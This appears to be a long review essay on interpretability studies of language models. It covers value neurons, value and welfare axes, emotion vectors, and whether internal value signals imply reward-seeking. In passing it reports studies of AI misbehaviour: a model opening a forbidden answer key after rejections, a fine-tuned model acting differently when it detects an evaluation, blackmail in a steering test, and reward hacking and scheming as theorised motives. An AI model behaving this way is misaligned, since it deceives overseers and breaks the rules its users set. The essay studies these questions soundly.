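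The probe may still capture information that length doesn't. When trained on MATH500 and tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.66 for length. A more convincing test would compare two models that fail on different questions. If each probe tracks its own model's chance of being right, it should predict that model's results on questions that only one of the two can solve. Probes that only track how hard a question looks in general would rank those questions the same way for both models.

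Xu and colleagues also looked for value neurons in the Qwen model from before its reinforcement learning. In the early layers they examined, the overlap between the top 1% of coordinates before and after training works out to about 16 out of 36, where chance would give fewer than one. The model therefore seems to have had much of what these coordinates encode before reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers. This makes them a poor candidate for a trace of the training reward, though a model could have learned from ordinary text which problems tend to go well.

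### What the ablation damaged

In separate tests, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates to zero in layer 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the 7-billion-parameter model. Without this change, the model's accuracy on MATH500 is 75.2%.

| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% |
| Top 1% from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Top 1% according to Wanda, a method for finding important parts of a network | 65.8% |
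| Top 1% from a probe trained only on the final reward | 66.4% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

The May version of the paper concludes that value neurons are necessary for reasoning and specifically tied to reward. The first conclusion is well supported for this model, because removing 36 coordinates in layer 5 left it with an accuracy of 1.2%.

The evidence for the second is much weaker, and two of the paper's comparisons count against it. The probe trained only on the final reward learned to predict exactly the same thing as the value probe. If the damage came from losing information about reward, removing the coordinates this probe relied on most should have done about as much damage as removing the value neurons. Removing them lowered the score by 8.8 points, slightly less than removing the coordinates Wanda selected, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 54.9.

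The TD training may explain the difference. It penalises every change in the probe's reading from one token to the next, so it favours coordinates that stay steady throughout an answer. Steady coordinates might encode the language, the topic or the fact that the text is a maths solution. Losing any of this information could ruin an answer without affecting an estimate of success.

The next-token probe is the other awkward comparison. A language model certainly needs information about the next token, yet removing the coordinates this probe relied on did no harm. A probe's weights are therefore an unreliable guide to what the model uses a coordinate for. Xu and colleagues used this probe to show that a method unrelated to reward finds different coordinates, which can be removed without harm. The result supports that claim, but it also shows that the method can miss information the model needs.

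A model that has lost only its estimate of success might persist with a failing method, but it should still be able to add. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests much broader damage. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is reasoning badly or writing gibberish.

The model also lost more accuracy on problems that take many steps. After the removal in layer 2, accuracy fell by 38 points on MATH500 and 40 on GSM8K, but by only 16 on ARC, whose questions usually take fewer steps. General damage to the model could produce this pattern. If it spoiled 5% of steps at random, 95% of one-step answers would be unaffected, but only 21% of 30-step solutions would be.

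Removing a small part of a model can badly damage its performance for many reasons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes small sets of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes performance collapse. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one attention head cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6%. It draws no conclusion from this result, partly because removing one of three randomly chosen heads in a second model lowered accuracy by 45 points.

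Zeroing the value neurons might do damage simply because they have unusually large activations, since zeroing any such coordinate changes the scale of all the others. Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of large-activation coordinates in layer 2. Zeroing the most damaging kind, known as rogue dimensions, lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This suggests that large activations don't explain most of the damage in layer 2, but the damage was greatest in layers 3 and 5, where a probe may have picked quite different coordinates.

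The November version is more cautious than the May one. It says the interventions offer "preliminary insights" and leaves for future work whether large activations are a confound and whether the probe is stable across different sets of solutions. If a probe trained on new solutions to the same problems picked different coordinates, it would make little sense to call any particular 36 "the value neurons".

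### Looking for prediction errors

The February version looked for dopamine neurons in solutions with surprising outcomes. It recorded each coordinate's highest point, after smoothing, in solutions that succeeded when the value probe had predicted failure, and each coordinate's lowest point in solutions that failed when the probe had predicted success. The "dopamine score" was the typical high point minus the typical low point, and the 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer counted as dopamine neurons.

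This score has a serious flaw: a coordinate can score high without carrying any information about success. Xu and colleagues first shifted and scaled every curve so that it averaged zero over the response. Almost any such curve rises above zero somewhere and falls below it somewhere else, whether the solution succeeds or fails. A coordinate that drifts between −2 and +2 in every response would therefore score 4. A fairer score would compare high points in surprising successes with high points in surprising failures.

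The paper's example, coordinate 1517 in layer 5, was on that list. It was also on the list for a second set of maths problems, but a coordinate that drifts widely would be on the list for any set. Its curves seem to be better evidence than the score used to select it. In one solution, it spiked around the 200th token, when the model derived a key result, and then fell back. In another, it dipped between the 300th and 400th tokens, where the model made a mistake. A prediction error should fall back after a spike, whereas a value signal should stay high. A few chosen examples can't show how often the coordinate behaves this way.

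Later versions use a better method, estimating each paragraph's TD error by having the model finish the solution several times from each paragraph break. Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict this error from the paragraph's average activations, and again found that a small share of the coordinates was enough.

The analysis included only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the errors averaged 0.281 over all layers. With cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, it was 0.152, 0.267 and 0.193, respectively. These correlations are low for a probe trained to predict those errors.

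Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the target. If the model finishes a problem 10 times from each paragraph break and its true chance of success is 50% throughout, about 12% of paragraphs will appear, by chance, to have an error larger than 0.3. No probe could predict those errors, so 0.281 may understate what the activations contain.

The cut-off also makes it harder to tell a TD error from a value. As derived earlier, a signal that carries only the current value will correlate with the TD error. The two are easiest to tell apart in paragraphs where the chance of success is high and stays high, because the value is then large and the error is zero, but the cut-off removes those paragraphs.

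The effect can be large. Suppose nine paragraphs in ten leave the chance of success unchanged and the tenth resets it to a random level between 0 and 1. The correlation between the current value and the TD error is then 0.22 over all paragraphs, but 0.89 among those with an error larger than 0.3. A probe that reads only how well the solution is going now could therefore seem to detect prediction errors very well. To rule this out, researchers could keep every paragraph and fit the probe's readings to the old and new values together. A true error signal should have equal and opposite weights on the two values.

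### Using the probe to guide a search

Xu and colleagues also used the dopamine probe to improve the model's answers. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, and a search program kept the one that the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 was 77.8%, compared with 75.0% for the best alternative method and 72.2% for picking at random. A different model, using a probe trained on MATH500, reached 94.4% on GSM8K, compared with 92.8% for the best alternative method.

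So the probe has picked up something useful about the quality of a paragraph, but the search can't show that this is a prediction error. All four candidates continue the same text, so they share the same earlier value V(s). If that value is 0.5 and the candidates would change it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, their TD errors are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Subtracting the same number from each value doesn't change the ranking, so a probe for current value would guide the search just as well as a probe for TD errors.

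The search isn't a causal test of the neurons either, because a program outside the network makes the choice. The closest test is an experiment in the appendix, which set the top 20% of value neurons to zero in earlier layers of a larger model. The curve of coordinate 1517 lost its shape, while removing a random 20% changed it little. But removing 1% can wreck a smaller model's reasoning, so removing the top 20% could disrupt almost any later activity.

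No experiment in the paper changes the dopamine neurons themselves and measures what the model does next, so it is unknown whether they affect the model's reasoning, let alone whether the model learns from them. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the coordinates as a next step. They also say that the names describe analogous computational roles, without establishing a biological correspondence.

### The same measurement under other names

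Researchers were predicting a model's success from its activations well before anyone used the term "value neurons". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained a "value head" to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be correct, and described their results in terms of correctness and confidence. In *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2026), Du, Dong and Ning found that a classifier could distinguish hidden "thoughts" that lead to right answers from those that lead to wrong ones. They wrote in their subtitle that the model "secretly encodes reward signals".

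All of these studies label answers as right or wrong and train something to predict the label. They use the terms "knowing", "correctness" or "reward" because of the framework each group had in mind, and a reader who saw only the data couldn't tell which study used which term.

In the older work, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models tended to answer "I don't know" when the probe's score was low, as one would expect if the score reflected confidence. Their probes, trained on trivia, carried over to other factual questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning, so there may be no single signal for being right. The probes' predictions improved up to the middle layers, but the value neurons come mostly from layers 2 to 5, where a model has had little chance to work out whether it can solve a problem and where clues such as length and topic are more likely to dominate.

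In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues probed the activations of reasoning models each time the models reached a possible answer. Stopping when the probe classified the answer as correct reduced token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. Evidently, the models had kept working after their activations contained good evidence that they were done, so, like Luo and Pan's agents, they didn't make full use of an estimate of success that a probe could read.

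The models in Xu and colleagues' comparison were also bad at reporting their chances of being right. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. For Phi-3.5-mini on ARC, the AUC was 0.29, so wrong answers tended to get higher ratings than right ones. If these small models have an internal sense of confidence, their written ratings seldom reflect it.

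### How to separate value from confidence

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward equals the chance of being right, so no recording can distinguish value from confidence. The results of Xu and colleagues fit equally well with a model that estimates its chance of being right and doesn't represent reward.

To separate the two, an experimenter has to change what answers are worth. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a hard question right and a 90% chance with an easy one. The prompt could state any of these rules before the model answers:

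| Rule | Value of the hard question | Value of the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 point for any answer | 1 | 1 |
| 10 points for getting the hard question right, 1 for the easy one | 6 | 0.9 |
| 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, 0 for passing | 0 | 0.6 |

A confidence signal should stay at 0.6 for the hard question and 0.9 for the other under every rule. A value signal should be equal for the two questions under the second rule and reverse their order under the third. Under the last rule, answering the hard question would earn 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so a sensible player would pass, and the question's value is 0. Passing is best whenever the chance of being right is below 75%. Across many questions, a value signal should therefore stay flat until that chance reaches 75% and then rise with it, while a confidence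 signal should rise over the whole range.

The experimenter has to find the signal with a probe trained under the ordinary scoring rule, then use the same probe without retraining it when the scores change. A probe trained on the new scores could learn to combine the model's confidence with the points in the prompt, and would then seem to detect value even if the model hadn't computed it.

The experimenter could check this by letting the model choose which question to attempt under the third rule. If it picks the hard question while the signal is still higher for the easy one, the signal is confidence and the model must weigh the points somewhere else. If the points don't affect its choices, we can conclude little from a constant signal, because the points may not be a reward for this model. A model could also have both signals, with confidence in earlier layers feeding into value in later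 ones. The value neurons might then contribute to a value signal without encoding value themselves.

Training reward needs a different test because the score never appears in the prompt. One could train a copy of the model with a faulty grader that rewards, for instance, a certain kind of wrong answer in geometry. If the original probe's reading for such answers rose along with the grader's scores, the signal would be following training reward, provided the copy still labelled those answers wrong when asked. Without that check, the training might simply have led the copy to treat them as right.

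*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test of whether an internal signal can stand in for reward during learning. A model moves through a maze, and after each move the experimenter steers its activations instead of giving written feedback. The push is strong and positive for reaching gold, strong and negative for mould, and weak and negative for an ordinary path. If the model comes to prefer gold, the experimenter swaps the pushes and checks whether the preference changes with them.

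Applying this to the value neurons would test much more than whether they predict correct answers. But a preference for gold could still come from confidence, because a model whose confidence suddenly rose after a move might infer that the move was right. The experimenter could repeat the maze with a rule that the player should make wrong moves. A reward signal should still make the model favour whatever preceded the positive push, while a signal that a move was right should now make the model avoid it.

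## Do language models have one direction for how well things are going?

Xu and colleagues looked for signals that predict right answers, mostly in maths. Two studies from mid-2026 claim more broadly that a language model has one direction in its activations for how well things are going, whatever the task. Jiang and colleagues found their direction in conversations that contain scores. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, in *How's it going?* (2026), found theirs by training models with rewards.

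### The value axis

Jiang and colleagues built a "value axis" for Qwen3-8B from 300 of the guessing games in which a player rewrites paragraphs and the user answers +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, wrote the player's part in Qwen's style so that the researchers could choose when the player worked out the hidden criterion. Each game used one of 50 criteria, such as mentioning a gemstone or including a percent sign. The player discovered the criterion between the second and sixth paragraphs and got every later paragraph right at the first attempt.

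The axis contrasts the words before the player meets the criterion with the words after, in the first paragraph following the discovery. At layers 21 and 22, it distinguished the two groups with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to build it, so it isn't just a direction for specific content such as gemstones or percent signs.

The axis could still partly represent position in the paragraph, because the words after the criterion is met always come later than the words before. To check, researchers could take paragraphs that never meet the criterion, split them at the same places, and see whether the axis separates the two parts.

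The axis also captures an odd moment for a measure of value, because by this paragraph the player has already worked out and stated the criterion. If the player has a 95% chance of earning the +1 before writing the gemstone and a 100% chance afterwards, the expected reward rises by only 0.1 (from 0.9 to 1, since a failure earns −1). Yet the requirement has gone from unmet to met, so the contrast may reflect completion as much as the likelihood of success.

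The better evidence comes from outside the game. Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, and the researchers asked it whether each answer was correct. Activation along the axis was higher on the reply "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't just respond to agreement. Even before the reply, activation along the axis distinguished the questions on which Qwen usually said "yes" from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

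Values along the axis were also lower in solutions where Qwen backtracked, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", and they dropped sharply just before the backtracking began. Jiang and colleagues compared solutions at similar lengths, so position can't easily explain this result.

Steering had matching effects. Adding the axis to the activations made Qwen more likely to say that an unfinished solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. Steering at layers near 21 gave similar results.

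A comparison of working and damaged programs fits less well with the idea that the axis estimates success. The researchers took 225 correct solutions to programming puzzles and damaged them in four ways. Shuffling the lines made the biggest difference to the axis (1.05 standard deviations), followed by replacing variable names with single letters (0.69). Logical bugs and syntax errors made less difference, even though a bug can make a program fail and renaming variables normally doesn't. This suggests that the axis follows how competent the code looks more closely than whether it will run. It doesn't refute the idea that the axis represents value, because a model might reasonably expect badly named code to be wrong more often.

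Qwen's readings on ordinary chat prompts raise a similar doubt. The prompts with the highest readings were mostly requests to extract something from a passage and return it in a fixed format, while some of the lowest were questions about whether Taiwan is part of China. The model did not show these trends before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jiang and colleagues interpret the trends as reflecting confidence. But a request for a number in a fixed format also leaves few possible replies, so the axis may partly track how predictable the next words are. Comparing readings on prompts with equally predictable replies would test this.

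### What preference training changes

Putting scores in a prompt can show how a model tracks reward in context, but not whether it represents what it was rewarded for in training. To test this, Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. They then placed each option in the assistant's reply and recorded which one had the highest reading on the axis. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

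The increase carried over to ordinary sentences that contained the word. When the researchers told a trained model to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote fewer code comments, as it did under positive steering. Models trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it.

These side effects are striking because the training included nothing about confidence or code. But the trained models picked the preferred word 88% of the time, so another word often ranked higher on the axis than the one the model would choose. The increase could also come from familiarity rather than preference, since training makes the word a more familiar reply and familiarity alone seems to raise readings on the axis. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to imitate worked solutions to school maths problems, with no scores or preferences, its readings rose on new solutions of the same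 kind. A useful control would train a model to write "accordion" often without presenting it as the better choice.

If the axis represented how desirable an option is, or how much the model wants it, steering the model up the axis on the option's name should make it pick that option more often. Jiang and colleagues tried this in the user's prompt, before the model had chosen. The model picked the option most often, about 38% of the time, with almost no steering, and less often when steered further in either direction. They conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course, not the desirability of the word.

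The axis could still carry the value of the present state, V(s), despite this result. Choosing between options requires an action value for each one, Q(s, a), so adding to V(s) at the word "accordion" needn't make "accordion" a better choice. As with the value neurons, though, the experiments so far can't distinguish V(s) from confidence.

Another direction in the same paper, the "boundary axis", did affect the model's choices. It compares the paragraph after the player's first success with the one where the player first tries the right criterion, before the user has confirmed it. Steering an option's name along this axis raised the rate at which the model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. Preference training also raised the preferred word's ranking on this axis in the prompt, but barely changed its ranking on the value axis there.

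The name "value" arguably fits the boundary axis better, because the player's expectation of a +1 rises between those two paragraphs. But this axis is also confounded, because the later paragraph follows a +1 and the earlier one doesn't. It may therefore represent the user's approval, which is closer to how Jiang and colleagues interpret it.

### Higher readings during evaluations

Jiang and colleagues also built a value axis for a larger model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B. Another team had fine-tuned a copy of this model on invented documents that describe "Wood Labs" as a company that evaluates AI, and had also trained the copy to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) in evaluations but not in ordinary use.

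The researchers gave both versions coding questions. Half of the prompts mentioned access to Wood Labs, which was their only sign of an evaluation. The original model's readings were about the same with and without this mention, but the fine-tuned copy's readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher with it.

The paper offers two explanations for the higher readings on Wood Labs prompts. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or evaluation may give it a clearer criterion for success, which is to use type hints. Training another copy to write type hints only in ordinary use would help to decide between them. Readings on the axis should then be higher for ordinary prompts if clear criteria raise them, but should stay higher for Wood Labs prompts if the model expects reward from evaluations.

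### The functional welfare axis

In the guessing games, the text shows what succeeded. Han and colleagues wanted to see how reward affects a model when nothing in the text sounds good or bad. They used reinforcement learning to train several models, including one with 4 billion parameters, to walk through a maze of emoji. The sample prompt gives the model's position and the emoji on the four neighbouring squares, and the model has to choose a direction. A ruler emoji marked the rewarded squares, which the researchers call gold, and a card index emoji marked the punished ones, which they call mould. Receipts marked the path. *functional-wellbeing*, an outside replication by Africa, lists the rewards as 20 for gold, −10 for mould and −0.1 per step on the path.

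The researchers made a gold vector by averaging the activations at moves onto gold and subtracting the average for other moves. They made a mould vector the same way. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, which suggests a single scale from bad to good.

Part of that opposition comes from how the vectors are calculated. Suppose training only made the three kinds of square equally distinct, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Subtracting the average of the other two corners from gold gives a vector that points from the centre towards gold, and the same calculation for mould gives one that points towards mould. These vectors are 120 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of −0.5, even though the triangle has no scale from bad to good.

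Han and colleagues also measured gold and mould from the path average instead. A triangle would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions, so the path lies roughly between gold and mould. Africa found a cosine of −0.86 in a model with 14 billion parameters, which is much more negative than a triangle would produce, unlike the −0.54 in the 4-billion-parameter model. A Llama model that failed to master the maze had a cosine of +0.09.

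The researchers then steered models with the vectors on unrelated tasks. The mould vector had four effects, and the gold vector reversed them:

- The model described itself and its situation more negatively.
- It backtracked more on maths problems, sometimes in long loops of self-doubt.
- It gave a lower probability that its own answers were true.
- It refused more requests.

Swapping the emoji, so that the card index earned points and the ruler lost them, produced the same effects. The vectors therefore don't depend on anything the models already associated with rulers or card indexes. The effects also held across model families and training algorithms.

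Surprisingly, the vectors worked just as well in models that had never seen the maze, including models with no post-training, so maze training didn't create the direction. Han and colleagues conclude that the training "recruited" an existing estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. They call this estimate functional welfare and make no claim about whether the models experience anything.

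The effects may not depend on reward, since they largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no score. A model that has learned to avoid mould usually reaches it by mistake or because it has no better move. Training in the maze could therefore have led the model to use a general direction for mistakes, which would also explain the self-doubt.

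The axis also tracked success on maths problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Gold readings were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, even when the model was similarly confident in both. Han and colleagues infer that the axis tracks more than confidence, since otherwise those readings should have been the same.

A safer claim is that the axis tracks more than stated confidence. Models often report their chances of being right inaccurately, so a better internal estimate could still separate right from wrong answers among those with similar reported confidence. *Do bots feel bad?* also notes that, for the maths problems, the measurement came just after the prompt had told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". That measurement can reflect the verdict the model has just read.

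The researchers also asked the trained models directly about the emoji. Han considers the answers unclear and probably a null result. Han doesn't think the models "like" the gold emoji outside the maze, though the team didn't study this rigorously. If Han is right, a model can learn to seek something in one setting, and have a strong internal signal for reaching it, without having a general attraction to it.

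### Is it the same direction?

Jiang and colleagues describe the welfare axis as related to their own because steering along either changes backtracking and stated confidence. Similar effects don't establish that the two are a single direction, since separate directions could both influence whatever makes a model write "Wait".

Emotions offer a way to compare the directions themselves. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors varied most along a dimension running from fear and panic to joy and optimism. An emotion's position on this dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant it is.

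In Han and colleagues' models, the vector for gold fell on the pleasant side of the corresponding emotion dimension and the vector for mould on the unpleasant side. Vectors made in the same way before maze training showed no such split. The cosine similarity between the welfare axis and this dimension was 0.12, well above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions in a model of this size. But the dimension accounts for only 1.4% (0.12²) of the axis's squared length.

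Emotion vectors also affect choices in a way the value axis didn't. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping with fraud, and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's name raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would then choose the altered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

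This could be evidence that pleasantness guides the model's preferences. It could also mean that a "blissful" vector changes how the model understands the activity, so that "format data into tables" reads more like something delightful. Pleasantness alone also doesn't explain the model's behaviour in a test where it could blackmail someone to get its way. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while steering towards "desperate" made it more common.

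The same vectors respond to emotions in the user, the assistant and fictional characters. They track the emotion relevant to the current words. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that holds the assistant's mood, though the model can keep track of it by attending to earlier tokens. This is consistent with a system that has learned to predict what people in a text will do next. On that view, the network represents the state of an assistant that sounds discouraged as it would any other character's.

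Nobody yet knows how far this applies to the welfare axis. *Do bots feel bad?* suggests checking whether the axis also follows other people's success when the model only watches them attempt a task. The review also reports that Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that controlled which tasks the model chose, and whose readings changed when the model took on a different persona. Removing that direction left the model's natural choices almost unchanged, so it is at most part of how the model chooses.

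### Agreement between wellbeing measures

If several measures of how well things are going agreed, a single underlying state would be a natural explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* tests this mostly through behaviour. The researchers showed models pairs of past conversations and asked which had made them happier, then fitted a scale to the answers. Creative work scored 1.32 on this scale and an attempted jailbreak (tricking a model into breaking its rules) scored −1.63. Separately, they asked each model to rate its happiness from 1 to 7 after a conversation, and gave it a tool for ending conversations.

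The measures agreed more closely in larger models, and models tended to end conversations that scored low. Inputs optimised to score well on the comparisons also raised the happiness ratings. But across 42 models, the correlation between comparisons and ratings averaged 0.47, which means that one measure explains just over a fifth of the variation in the other.

A model that has learned which conversations a helpful assistant would be expected to enjoy can also easily give consistent answers to two questions about happiness without any internal state of happiness. A larger model has probably learned this better. The tool for ending conversations provides a stronger test because it involves an action, but a model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might both end those conversations and describe them as unhappy.

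Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such measures are arbitrary because developers can train a model to score well or badly on any indicator, and researchers can choose indicators that suit the model. They add that researchers have no outside check on their choice comparable to a patient's illness, which can expose a bad diagnosis. They reject agreement between measures as a remedy, because every measure depends on the same trainable weights and one round of training can shift them all.

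This is a serious objection to scores for welfare in the ordinary sense. It is weaker against the claim that a direction estimates success, because we can check whether a proof was valid or a program ran. A direction whose score stayed high when proofs failed would be a bad estimate of success, even if it closely matched the model's reports of happiness.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reply to Xiao and colleagues that functional welfare needs only to explain behaviour. To find out whether different indicators change together and predict behaviour in new settings, they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers to both impossible puzzles and ordinary requests. They compared a judge's ratings of frustration in the replies, the model's own reports, probes for frustration and desperation, and a replication of the welfare axis.

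Every indicator moved towards distress, but they peaked in different situations. The judge's ratings, the frustration probe and the welfare axis peaked when the researchers rejected ordinary requests. Self-reports peaked when a critic kept changing the requirements. The desperation probe peaked in conversations with a user in crisis, where nobody rejected anything. On the puzzles, the judge's ratings showed a good deal of frustration, but the frustration probe hardly moved. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the model has a family of related states rather than a single one.

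The probes did predict rule-breaking, which is separate from the model's tone. After seven rejections, the model broke rules in 65% of trials, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, mostly by opening an answer key it had been told not to read. Each standard deviation on either probe predicted about 1.3 times the odds of rule-breaking, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. But steering the model towards desperation lowered the rate of rule-breaking by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering along a random direction did. The steering was weak, so whatever the probes measure may still cause rule-breaking, but so far the evidence shows only a correlation.

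### Separating the explanations

The value axis and the welfare axis could each represent at least four things: expected reward, confidence in being right, how pleasant the content is, or how well things are going for whichever character is speaking. These are usually correlated, since an assistant that solves a problem tends to be right, sound cheerful and please the user. The following tasks distinguish between them.

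| Task | Expected score | Confidence that the work is right | Content | Speaker's fortunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a flood's death toll correctly, when right answers earn a point | High | High | Unpleasant | Good |
| Give the same answer when only wrong answers earn a point | Low | High | Unpleasant | Poor |
| Write a convincing speech for a ruined gambler, when convincing speeches earn a point | High | High | Unpleasant | Poor |
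| Write a speech for a gambler who has just won, but break the length limit and earn nothing | Low | Low | Pleasant | Good |

In the first two tasks the speaker is the assistant, and how well things go for it depends on the score. No two columns follow the same pattern, so if the axis tracked only one of these quantities, the results would show which one. The experimenter should fix the axis beforehand and measure it at the end of each answer, before the prompt gives any verdict. Each task would need many versions, with different disasters and characters, because floods and gamblers have associations of their own. The axis will probably track a mixture of quantities. It might, for example, fall for both unpleasant content and low confidence.

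Steering needs a similar separation. If a is the welfare axis and p is the pleasantness dimension, both of length 1, the experimenter can remove the part of a that lies along p:

a′ = a − (a · p)p

Because the cosine is 0.12, a′ keeps more than 99% of the original vector's length. If steering with a′ still causes backtracking and self-doubt but no longer makes the model describe itself more gloomily, the four effects don't come from one underlying state. If steering with a′ still causes all four, pleasantness as the emotion vectors define it doesn't explain them.

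To find out whether the value and welfare axes are the same, researchers would have to extract both from one model and compare them in the same layers. A cosine similarity near 1 would show that they are the same. If it is lower, researchers could steer along the welfare axis in an early layer while holding the value axis at its normal level in every later layer. If the model then stops backtracking, the welfare axis affects backtracking through the value axis. If it backtracks as much as before, the model has at least two ways of representing that things are going badly.

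## Does an internal value signal show that a model seeks reward?

A chess program estimates its chance of winning from each position and picks the move that leads to the best estimate. The estimate predicts the final score and guides the program's choices, so it represents value by almost any standard, but the program has no concept of its own training. If a bug in the training code had counted every stalemate as a win, the program would have learned to aim for stalemates, and it would keep aiming for them if the developers fixed the bug without training it further. A system that chose moves because it expected the training code to score them well would stop aiming for stalemates as soon as it learned of the fix.

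Exploiting a flawed score, knowing what a grader rewards and choosing for the sake of the score can occur separately in a language model too. A value signal doesn't show that the model is doing any of them.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor results on the true reward. For example, correct code might pass only 9 of 10 tests because one test is wrong, while code that just prints the expected outputs passes all 10. Switching to the second raises the score but makes the program useless. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that, under this kind of definition, whether a model is reward hacking depends on the model and two reward functions, the true one and the one used in training. The same activations could therefore belong to a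 reward hacker or to a well-trained model, depending on how the developers scored it.

Knowing what earns a high score isn't enough for reward-seeking either. A reward model computes the score itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose output is a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features:

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

A reward model never chooses an action, so it can't seek the reward it computes, even though its internal features affect that reward. In one such model, a feature for calculations and programming has a weight of about +0.0008. Raising that weight makes the model reward such content more and has no effect on answers where the feature is inactive.

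*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor during ordinary use.

| System | Exploits a flawed score | Represents what the grader rewards | Chooses because of it |
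|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program with the stalemate bug | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model | No | Yes | No |
| Coding model that skips hard tests out of habit | Yes | No | No |
| Model that knows the grader's tastes but follows the user | No | Yes | No |
| Reward-seeker with a faultless grader | No | Yes | Yes |

Any of these systems except the reward model, which has no task of its own, could contain an accurate estimate of its chance of success. Such an estimate is weak evidence that a system seeks reward. For example, readings on the value axis rose when a prompt hinted at an evaluation, but raising them for one option didn't make the model choose that option.

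### Does training select for reward-seeking?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a mechanical reason to doubt that a model trained with reward seeks it. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. When a robot earns reward for putting away trash, this strengthens computations such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Thoughts about reward can gain strength only if they already influence what the robot does. Turner questions why we should expect them to, any more than we would expect a robot trained in a blue room to put away trash for the sake of blue walls.

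In response to the common argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner says that it selects equally strongly for whatever always comes with reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

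This is a good argument against treating reward-seeking as inevitable, but it is weaker for language models than for robots. Pretraining includes text about graders, test suites and reward, so a language model may reason about its score in the first episodes of reinforcement learning, and training can then reinforce that reasoning. Turner says in the essay that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet tried to analyse. He also allows that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, but each task-specific skill only on its own task.

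A central argument for the opposing view, made by Højmark and colleagues, is that tracking the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function. They cite Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, among other work. Carlsmith distinguishes terminal "training-gamers", which pursue reward as an end in itself, from instrumental ones, which pursue it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research compares this with Ajeya Cotra's distinction between "sycophants" and "schemers".

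Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, put these positions into one framework. In their account, a pattern of computation gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced. Suppose a model trains on 100 coding problems, and 5 of them have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that only wants to write correct code earns 95 rewards. At least three others could earn all 100:

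- a reward-seeker
- a schemer, which wants influence after training for some long-term purpose
- a "kludge" of narrower motives, such as writing correct code in general but matching the expected output whenever a test looks wrong.

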